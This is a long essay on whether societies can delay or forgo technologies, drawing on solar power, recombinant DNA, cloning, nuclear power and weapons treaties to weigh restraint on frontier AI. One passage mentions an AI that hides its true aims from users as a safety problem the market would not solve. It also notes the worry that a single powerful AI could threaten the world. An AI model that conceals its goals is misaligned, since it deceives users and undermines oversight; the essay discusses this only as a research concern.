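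Even so, solar power has become much cheaper and more widely used. The inflation-adjusted price of solar panels fell from about $106 per watt in 1976 to 38 cents in 2019, according to Our World in Data. By 2024 Chinese factories were selling panels for around 10 cents a watt. World solar capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to about 1,860 at the end of 2024. Solar supplied 6.9 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and 8.8 per cent in the first half of 2025, according to the energy think tank Ember.

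Each doubling of total capacity has cut the price of solar panels by about a fifth, so ten doublings reduce it to about 11 per cent of its starting level. Early buyers were therefore paying partly to make later panels cheaper, like the first 20 buyers of technology B. Satellites were one of the first markets. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand. In 2018, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik analysed why costs fell between 1980 and 2012. They found that public and private research mattered most over the whole period, and that large-scale production became nearly as important after 2001. They concluded that policies that enlarged the market played a key role in both.

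Without subsidies, cheap solar power would probably have come much later, because electricity companies had little reason to buy panels at the prices of the 1980s. A determinist can still say that it was always possible and would have come eventually, which may be true. Barnett and colleagues hold that societies can easily restrict a technology when good substitutes exist, citing nuclear energy. Solar power shows that a society can also pay to create a substitute that doesn't exist yet.

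Solar power has not yet replaced fossil fuels, which still produced nearly 60 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. Solar also had the unusual advantage of being a close substitute for them, since electricity from a panel runs a kettle exactly as well as electricity from coal.

### Changing the order of inventions

Drago's strategy of differential technological development goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which proposed slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom combined this with a rather determinist conjecture, that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. If that is right, people cannot prevent a dangerous technology forever, but they might still change which technologies arrive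 before it.

The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them are eventually developed. Bostrom thought it might be better for superintelligent AI to come before advanced nanotechnology, because a well-behaved AI could make nanotechnology safer, while nanotechnology would do little to make AI safer. If each carried a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, developing nanotechnology first would expose humanity to both risks, about 19 per cent in total. The total would be 10 per cent if AI came first and then removed the danger from nanotechnology.

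Later versions focus more on what to build. Jonas Sandbrink, Dafoe and three colleagues distinguished several kinds of protective technology in 2022, and Dafoe described three of them to 80,000 Hours. One makes a dangerous technology safer, as a seat belt does for a car. Another defends society against harm, as a vaccine does. The third replaces a harmful technology, as wind or solar power can replace fossil fuels. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" (defensive acceleration), which emphasises speeding up defences more than slowing other technologies.

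The seat belt is Dafoe's clearest example, because it doesn't depend on the combustion engine. People could have invented a good one before the car, instead of decades later. But invention alone isn't enough. After Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, many drivers ignored seat belts until governments required drivers to wear them, beginning with the Australian state of Victoria in 1970.

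### Dafoe's doubts

Dafoe thinks the strategy is very important but hard to carry out. Someone has to find two paths that would both work with some extra effort. Finding even one is difficult, because anyone who knows the next workable step in a technology could build a very good business on it. The next task is to predict where each path leads, including the later inventions that grow out of it and their side effects. The work also has to be something others would not have done anyway.

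Dafoe applied this last point to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers use those predictions to train the first model. RLHF helped turn programs that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions. People worried about the safety of advanced AI did much to develop RLHF. But companies can't sell an assistant that ignores its users, so Dafoe suggested that even without any safety funding, the market might have produced something equivalent perhaps two years later.

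Those two years are a guess, and Wiblin raised the objection that RLHF also made AI more useful and so may have sped up the whole field. The safety benefit depends on how long before a danger the technique that protects against it arrives. If RLHF came two years early, the world gained a year and a half if it brought dangerous AI forward by six months, but lost a year if it brought it forward by three years. Nobody knows the real figure. Even a one-year gain would be considerable, though, since that is about the lead Amodei hoped to get from export controls.

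Dafoe still considers safety research a very good bet. He recommends looking for problems the market won't solve in time, such as an AI that hides its true aims. Customers leave when an assistant is rude or useless, but they can't complain about a deception they haven't noticed. Wiblin adds that safety research largely avoids the problem of choosing between two paths, because hardly anyone wants AI that disobeys its developers. The only question is how much more of it to do than companies would do by themselves.

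### What was open in AI's own history

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than their rivals. Researchers had the main components of today's neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them badly. Graphics chips, developed for video games, happen to suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, researchers could do similar work with a few machines full of graphics chips.

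Cheap computing may have been bound to make neural networks practical, as Dafoe argued, but Hooker's history suggests that the kind of computing mattered too. Chip designers now build for neural networks, so an idea that needs different calculations starts at a disadvantage, much like technology B. Hooker mentions capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images that runs poorly on existing chips. She gives good evidence that hardware delayed neural networks by decades, but weaker evidence that a different kind of AI could have won, because nobody has built the chips on which capsule networks might have done well.

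Drago argues that people's decisions have brought general AI decades closer, and cites expert forecasts of the time remaining, which have become ten times shorter since 2020. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all frontier AI, although he thinks secrecy would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors pledged a billion dollars and gave roughly $135 million, expecting no return. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 even though, he writes, most people at the company did not expect it to succeed.

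The forecasts are poor evidence for that, because experts may have shortened them after learning that AI had always been closer than they thought. Secrecy about the transformer would probably have delayed other companies somewhat, but researchers elsewhere had published its central mechanism, attention, in 2014, and all eight of the transformer's inventors later left Google. ChatGPT also had close rivals. Google had a chatbot called LaMDA, and Anthropic had an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022, but neither company had released its model to the general public. This looks like multiple discovery, so a popular chatbot would probably have appeared within a few years whatever OpenAI did.

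Google and Anthropic had working chatbots but held them back until OpenAI released ChatGPT. Within months, Google, Anthropic and others were selling rival products. The technology was nearly ready in several places, but its release date and the commercial race that followed depended on a decision that OpenAI could have made differently.

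## The view that societies can refrain from building a technology

Katja Grace, who has argued that AI need not be an arms race, thinks people hold technologies back far more often than the rush to build AI after ChatGPT suggests. Restraint here means deciding not to develop or deploy a technology that seems feasible and useful. In her 2022 essay, she complains that people treat slowing a technology as radical and unheard-of, when the world pursues very few of the technologies it could.

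She starts with machines that have no value, such as one for spreading caviar on roads. Nobody builds them, and no economic force pushes anyone to. She argues that an advanced AI belongs in the same category if it would probably destroy whoever switched it on. People might build it by mistake, but they'd have no reason to want it. She recognizes a weakness in this argument, which is that the people running AI companies may think the odds are much better than that. Most of her case therefore rests on technologies that people did want.

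According to Grace, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also lists nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), new recreational drugs and human cloning. She guesses that worries about safety or ethics drastically slowed progress in each case. People also neglect valuable things without any such worry. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing roughly 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

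Of Grace's examples, only cloning comes close to prevention. The strep A ban delayed a vaccine, and many countries grow genetically modified crops while others refuse them. The examples therefore show that people can resist economic pressure for decades, but not that they can keep a valuable technology from ever existing. Grace mostly makes the weaker claim. She thinks people wrongly treat any delay that can't last forever as worthless. For AI, the measures she has in mind include moving researchers to other work, agreeing in advance when laboratories should pause, publishing less and reducing the supply of compute.

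She adds that countries with quite different cultures have often become similarly cautious without a treaty. This happened with human genetic modification, and it weakens the assumption that restraint requires something like a world government, although countries also copy one another's enthusiasm for technologies.

### Technologies that nobody remembers

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, describes more technologies that were delayed or abandoned. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody saw the opportunity. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet, and in the early 1990s the American military research agency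 DARPA dropped a ten-year programme to build "machines that think". Many of Maas's other examples are weapons. At one point he had about 160 candidate cases, many of which he said needed much more analysis.

Several examples in his essay are weak evidence of deliberate restraint. It includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, a story that Japanese historians reject. It also attributes the decline of early electric cars to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries and missing power lines explain more. The cases of the sawmills and the flying shuttle count against the view that inventions arrive as soon as they become possible, but they don't show that a society can hold back on purpose, because nobody judged the technology useful and then turned it down.

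Maas's argument about evidence is stronger than his list. The dangerous weapons that governments built are well known, while the projects they rejected are barely recorded, if at all. People who do learn of a rejected project tend to assume that it would never have worked and that its sponsors would have raced to build it if they had seen a chance. The gaps in the record and this assumption both make restraint look rarer than it was. Suppose societies face 100 feasible but worrying technologies, build 70 and decline 30. If historians know about 90 per cent of those built and 20 per cent of those declined, they will count 63 built and 6 declined. They will conclude that societies hold back about 9 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

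But someone collecting refusals can make the opposite mistake by counting the many cancelled projects that were bad ideas. Counting 40 hopeless projects along with the 6 real refusals would raise the rate to 42 per cent. Maas concedes that in some of his cases the sponsors thought the technology unworkable, redundant or too expensive. In a few, the reasons seem to have been risk, treaty commitments, reputation or public pressure. Those few matter most for AI, and the only way to identify them is to find records of what people believed when they decided.

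Hardly anyone has investigated cases in which people had incentives to build a technology but didn't. In 2023, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list from Grace's research group, AI Impacts, had three investigated cases and eleven plausible ones that the group had not investigated.

Maas doesn't expect restraint on AI to be easy. He thinks restraint was easier in the past when a technology needed long development with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judges these features absent or weaker in AI, and thinks AI also lacks much of what made joint bans on weapons possible. He calls restraint a backup strategy. The commercial difference has grown since he wrote, because AI companies now sell each model while developing the next.

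### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The best-known case of scientists stopping their own work began in June 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course about her plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene through the population and urged Berg to stop the work at once. Mertz gave up the project. Berg saw no real danger at first, but after talking to colleagues he decided not to continue either.

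Two years later, a new method made it much easier to join DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee chaired by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including some with tumour viruses and some that would make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), everyone complied, even though some disagreed. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the request but soon changed his mind. In the podcast interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* (Hear This Idea), Grace recalls that one objector compared science to going into a jungle where a tiger might eat you.

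The full pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, in California, recommended that the research continue under safety rules. *Trust in Science* explains that scientists couldn't learn how dangerous the experiments were without doing some of them. The conference therefore required containment in every experiment. Its second principle, as given in *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, was that the effectiveness of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The US National Institutes of Health made the resulting guidelines a condition of funding, and other researchers followed them voluntarily. The guidelines became looser as evidence came in, and by 2015 they imposed few constraints.

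The moratorium delayed some promising research by months, and the rules slowed other work for some years. Nobody knows whether the moratorium prevented a disaster. Grace says she is unsure how dangerous the experiments were.

The pause also came just before companies began to commercialize the technology. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In the race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new safety rules. Yi sees little evidence that the rules effectively controlled the technology once that race began. Grace suspects that slowing a technology is much easier when no particular people stand to make a fortune from it the following year, and the timing of these events supports her view.

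Even before that point, self-restraint of this kind is unusual. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases that were somewhat similar to AI. Such efforts were more likely when the field was small, the risks were vivid, respected scientists supported them and the government seemed ready to intervene.

### Cloned and edited children

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has shown that a cloned human exists. A company with ties to a UFO religion claimed in 2002 that a cloned baby had been born, but it never produced any evidence.

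National laws, medical bodies and public disgust did the most to prevent human reproductive cloning. Britain made it a crime in 2001. Talks on a binding United Nations treaty failed because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The United States has never passed a federal law against reproductive cloning.

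Doctors also had practical reasons not to clone humans. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. People also give up little by not cloning, since most infertile couples can use ordinary fertility treatment or a donor. Human cloning is the clearest case here of people preventing a technology, at least so far, but fewer people wanted it than any of the others.

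Some parents have a better reason to want heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting person can pass the change on. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made such editing practical after 2012. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Congress also barred the US drug regulator from considering any trial.

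This restraint held for three years, until the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. A court sent him to prison for three years, and China then made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

Grace mentions He Jiankui's prison sentence as a sign that countries do hold back. A determinist could reply that the norm failed to prevent the birth of gene-edited children, since he showed that a scientist with modest resources could break it in secret. But nobody is known to have repeated the experiment in the eight years since he announced it, and the condemnation probably made it harder for anyone who wanted to. Restraint has again required giving up fairly little, because all but a few couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have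 their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. The restraint may not last, because American start-ups began raising money for embryo editing in 2025.

### Mirror bacteria

The newest case concerns mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life mostly uses one. Natural proteins contain left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed.

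In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. In the worst case, it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought building one would take at least another decade. They asked colleagues not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence of safety emerged. Kate Adamala, one of the group, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

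Societies would give up few direct benefits by not building mirror bacteria. Mirror-image proteins could make long-lasting drugs, because the body's enzymes break them down slowly, but chemists can make many such molecules without a living mirror cell. Deciding where to stop the research is harder, because a mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins, would make these drugs easier to produce but would also be a big step towards a mirror bacterium.

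The episode is almost no evidence that restraint works, because nobody could have built the technology in those two years anyway. It is better evidence that a small field can agree on a danger early, before companies depend on the work. Such agreements can also break down quickly. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa describes how climate scientists long treated geoengineering research as taboo, although cooling the planet might be worth trillions of dollars a year. The editor of a major climate journal then broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold.

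### Nuclear power in the United States

Americans wanted nuclear power much more than anyone wanted cloning. After the 1973 oil crisis, the Nixon administration called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, according to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024). The country has never had much more than a tenth of that number. In a case study for AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger found that only two American reactors begun after 1978 had been completed, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

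The federal government never banned reactors, though some states barred new ones. California, for example, has allowed none since 1976, pending a way to dispose of the waste. Heninger mainly blames the national decline on safety rules that became stricter and kept changing while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. He can't tell whether opponents of nuclear power wanted this result or whether the regulator had no reason to care about getting plants built.

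Others give more weight to different causes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) points to construction delays, cost overruns, safety fears and long-lived waste. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than planners expected. About 40 per cent of the cancellations came before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, so the accident can't have started the decline. It seems to have worsened it, as companies abandoned 32 half-built reactors between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) adds commercial rivalry as a cause. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, fossil-fuel companies gave more money to American politicians, and those donations were associated with more votes against nuclear power.

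Most of the cost of building reactors in the United States probably doesn't come from the technology itself, because South Korea builds them for about a quarter of the price.

To estimate what the United States gave up, Heninger supposes that better rules had allowed reactors to supply another fifth of its electricity. If they had replaced coal, Americans would save about $16 billion a year and avoid about 20,000 early deaths from air pollution. If they had replaced natural gas, Americans would save almost nothing directly and avoid about 2,000 deaths.

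Larger estimates depend on stronger assumptions. Poberejsky and Gex estimate 2.3 million avoidable deaths between 1979 and 2020, but only by assuming that reactors would have become about three times as powerful and would supply 94 per cent of the grid. Makarin and colleagues estimate that Americans lost 141 million years of life because of the decline after Chernobyl. That figure depends on how much building would have resumed without the accident, since the last successful American projects of that era had started eight years before it.

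It is debatable whether the move away from nuclear power was restraint. Italians chose it openly when they voted against nuclear power in 1987. They had closed all four of their plants by 1990, and they rejected new ones in 2011 with 94 per cent of the vote. In the United States, many separate decisions nearly ended new construction, though no one decided that the country should stop building plants.

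The United States delayed most of its nuclear construction by decades but never gave up the technology, and the stoppage may now be ending. According to Kaufman (2026), no commercial plant was under construction for the 777 days between the completion of Vogtle in March 2024 and the start of work on a demonstration plant in Tennessee. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction of a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, its first such approval for a commercial reactor in nearly a decade (NRC, 2026). In July it proposed much looser licensing rules (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026).

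### Substitutes and advantages

Barnett and colleagues respond to two of these cases, nuclear power and human cloning. They say it is easy to hold back a technology when an alternative works about as well and costs little more, and people without nuclear power could still burn coal, oil or gas. They accept that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but they argue that even fully developed cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one human generation. Their claim covers only technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages, and they regard nuclear weapons as the proper test.

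This answer is fair only if people can tell beforehand which technologies have substitutes and which bring large advantages. With cloning they could, because anyone in 1998 could have worked out that a government cloning its best scientists that year would have to wait until about 2023 for the first clones to turn 25. So the objection holds, and cloning is weak evidence about AI.

This argument is weaker for nuclear power. American officials had promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and the plan for 1,000 reactors shows that the government expected an enormous benefit. Based on the forecasts at the time, nuclear power might well have seemed like a technology no country could forgo. Coal and gas look like adequate substitutes now partly because those forecasts were wrong.

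The forecasts may also have turned out wrong partly because of the restraint. Korzekwa notes that each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of reactors until about 1970. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn to make them cheaply and safely. Solar panels got cheaper because governments paid for them while they were still expensive. If a society stops building one technology and keeps building its rival, the rival will eventually tend to look like a good substitute.

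A coal plant could be nearly as cheap as a reactor for the company that owned it, but its smoke harmed the people who breathed it. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would therefore have gone to the public as better health, which no company could have charged for. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show people resisting strong temptation.

The substitutes objection also implies that countries short of fuel would have built reactors. France did, and it gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from them. Italy also has little fuel of its own, but it closed its plants and relied on imported energy. France could have imported energy too, so the availability of imports doesn't explain why the two countries chose differently.

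A fairer test would use only what people know when they decide: how soon the technology will pay off, how much of the gain its builder will keep, and what the next best option costs. By that test, Barnett and colleagues are right about cloning but only partly right about nuclear power. The builders of nuclear power kept too little of the gain, which is a different reason from the one Barnett and colleagues give.

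### Where frontier AI fits

The table shows how each case fares on the same test, how easily others can detect the work, and how many actors would have to hold back.

| Case | Advantage to the builder | Substitutes | Detection | Actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Large, but years away | Few | Hard, but colleagues knew one another's work | A small field |
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Good for most couples | Hard before a birth | Many clinics and laboratories |
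| Heritable genome editing | Small so far | Good for most couples | Hard before a birth | Many clinics and laboratories |
| US nuclear power | Moderate, as the public would get much of the gain | Good, but dirtier | Very easy | Dozens of companies, one regulator |
| Mirror bacteria | Small | Good for most uses | Hard | A few research groups |
| Frontier AI | Large, quick and easy to sell | Partial | Moderate | A handful of companies |

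Of the technologies in the table, frontier AI offers the largest and quickest advantage. A developer can sell a model soon after training it, and Korzekwa expected companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Many researchers have also built careers on AI, whereas the field of geoengineering had barely started when the taboo on it took hold.

Frontier AI has only partial substitutes. Human workers can do many of the same jobs, but more slowly and usually at a higher price. Existing models are a closer substitute for the next model, so a society that stopped at today's models would keep their capabilities. It would give up any discoveries that only a better model could make, and nobody can know beforehand how much those would be worth.

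Detection is moderately easy because training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, which is hard to hide, but finding out what the data centre is doing is harder. Korzekwa points out that a half-built nuclear plant is unmistakable, while a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. The small number of actors is the feature most favourable to restraint, since a few companies in the United States and China could slow frontier development by themselves if they agreed to. That number could grow as compute gets cheaper.

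The table leaves out how many failures the world can tolerate. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two plants are about twice as bad as one, and He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk without endangering anyone else. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world, in which case rules as effective as those for nuclear power would not be enough. This matters most to someone who wants to prevent dangerous AI altogether. Someone who wants a few more years for safety research could accept many more violations, provided the violators were well behind the companies that followed the rules.

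## Whether states give up weapons that bring an advantage

Barnett and colleagues argue that the proper test of restraint is nuclear weapons, which are far more powerful than any alternative and which many countries built and kept despite efforts to stop them. They also list other failures of control. Catholic monarchies censored printing presses but could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers got the designs out. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years.

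In these last three cases, somebody had already built the technology, and governments were trying to control who else got it or what they did with it. Preventing anyone from building it is a different problem. Nuclear weapons are a useful test because governments attempted both, with very different results.

### The Baruch Plan

Nobody prevented the development of the atomic bomb. By the start of the Second World War, scientists around the world knew that one was possible in theory, and five countries began work on it. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August.

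*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how governments then tried to put the weapon under international control. In March 1946 a group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up the most detailed American proposal. The group assumed that inspecting other countries' plants would not be enough, so it proposed that a United Nations agency own all the raw material for bombs and run every dangerous activity itself. The United States would hand over its weapons in stages. The agency would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the agreement collapsed.

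The financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the United Nations in June. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters and to punish violators swiftly, possibly with atomic bombs. The Soviets would take the first risk by allowing a survey of their resources before the Americans had given up much. Under the Soviet counter-proposal, the United States would go first by destroying its bombs within three months, and each country would punish its own violators.

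Ten countries voted for the American plan that December. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". The two powers distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. But some circumstances were favourable, since only one country had the weapon and everyone remembered a terrible war. The episode is therefore fairly strong evidence for one of Barnett and colleagues' claims, that great powers in conflict find it very hard to give up a decisive weapon together.

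### Forecasts of a nuclear crowd

Efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading have gone much better than people expected. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. In late 2026 there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

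People who think restraint works often quote this forecast, but Kennedy made it partly to win support for a ban on nuclear tests. He said these outcomes might follow "unless we are successful". The secret study behind the forecast is more informative. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reproduces the estimates that Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had given Kennedy a month earlier, in a table of countries that had no bomb but that McNamara thought could test one within six years.

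| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation, according to McNamara | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Never built one |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Probably had weapons by the late 1960s |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Gave up its programme |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built one |
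| Italy | 5–6 | Low | Never built one |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Never built one |

Three of the eight built the bomb. McNamara was better at guessing which countries wanted it than which could make it first. Canada and Sweden were closer to being able to build one than India, but only India did. This counts against the view that a technology follows automatically from the ability to build it. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 states that have at some time had a latent nuclear capacity, meaning roughly that they could make the material for a bomb, and only ten that have obtained one.

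Matthijs Maas, who collects cases of restraint, counts about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says states abandoned most of them. This is true, but only if the count includes states that merely explored the idea. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) lists 31 countries that at least explored nuclear weapons, 17 that launched a programme and ten that acquired weapons. (Another summary of the paper gives 16 launches.) So about two-thirds of the countries that explored the idea stopped short of a bomb, but nearly 60 per cent of those that launched a programme got one. Deciding against a bomb after a feasibility study is also restraint, but it is easier than abandoning a programme already under way.

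Only South Africa has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six, ended the programme in 1989 and took the weapons apart. By then the Cold War was ending, South Africa's border wars were winding down and the white government could see that it might soon lose power.

Ukraine is a weaker example of a state giving up nuclear weapons than people often suppose. It had the world's third-largest stockpile when the Soviet Union broke up, but Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) does not count it as a nuclear power because it never had operational control of the weapons. HCSS (2025), a Dutch research centre, says Ukraine could have used them to start its own programme. In 1994 it agreed to give them up, and received security "assurances" from Russia, Britain and the United States. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later and invaded the rest of the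 country in 2022. Herzog (2025) writes in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* that renouncing nuclear weapons is a sacrifice for every state because nobody can predict future threats, and Ukraine shows how large that sacrifice might be.

### Why most countries stopped

Alliances probably did the most to keep states from building nuclear weapons. The book *Atomic Assurance* begins in 1977, when American officials feared that South Korea would build a bomb. A South Korean nuclear scientist told the American ambassador that the United States could solve the problem by extending its nuclear protection. West Germany, Italy, Canada, Japan and Australia also had American protection.

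This supports the determinist's case, because an ally's bomb is a substitute for one's own. Japan gave up owning nuclear weapons but kept much of the safety they bring. Sweden is harder to explain this way. It belonged to no alliance, yet in the 1960s it gave up its plans for a bomb after working towards one for about two decades. By then public opposition had grown, and the armed forces had decided they would rather spend the money on conventional weapons. Some historians think Swedish leaders quietly counted on American help anyway.

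Cost only partly explains why states have forgone nuclear weapons. In a 1963 estimate, included in a National Security Archive collection (2005), American intelligence analysts judged that a basic capability, enough for two weapons a year, was relatively cheap. They put the cost of a minimal programme, up to the first test, at about $140 million to $180 million, or less than $2 billion today. Sweden or Canada could have afforded that. Missiles, aircraft and an arsenal large enough to survive a surprise attack cost far more, and a state with only a basic capability might have become a target without being safe from attack.

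Countries that wanted a bomb anyway met obstacles. The hardest part of building one is making highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large, specialised plants that only a few countries could supply. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025.

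It is hard to say how much the treaty's norm contributed, because the countries that signed most willingly often had the least reason to want a bomb. One failed prediction gives a hint. In 1965 a committee advising President Lyndon Johnson thought that a major American effort could halt or slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but that other countries were unlikely to hold back indefinitely if the United States and the Soviet Union kept racing (Office of the Historian, *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*). The two superpowers raced for another twenty years, and very few countries joined them. A 1985 American intelligence review, which Lavoy also describes, found that incentives to build a bomb had been weaker than analysts once thought, and that the disincentives had grown because the superpowers were jointly enforcing the rules.

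Barnett and colleagues are right that the strongest military powers built the weapon and that none of them has given it up. But they treat its spread as evidence for the same conclusion, when it spread slowly and to few countries. The strongest powers' record offers little comfort to a country worried about frontier AI, but the weapon's limited spread offers some, especially if that country would be satisfied with keeping the most dangerous systems in a few hands.

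### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. No treaty required this, and the Soviet Union offered nothing in return.

The biological weapons Nixon gave up probably worked. American trials at sea in the 1960s had suggested that a single aircraft could infect people across an enormous area. But germs act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The biologist Matthew Meselson also argued to officials that a cheap way of killing huge numbers of people would mostly help countries that could not afford nuclear weapons. The United States, as the richest country in the world, therefore had a selfish reason to discourage others from developing one.

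The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. It had no formal verification system and, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes, became notorious for violations. The Soviet Union, which had helped to write the treaty, committed the worst of them. Soon after signing, it set up a network of institutes called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

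Former Soviet scientists have said that many of their colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. They were wrong, but the treaty gave them no way to find out. Because it had no inspections, the treaty mainly restrained governments that had already lost interest in the weapon.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires inspections, which the biological treaty does not. Members must declare their stocks and factories and let inspectors watch them being destroyed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty on AI, reports that states declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared.

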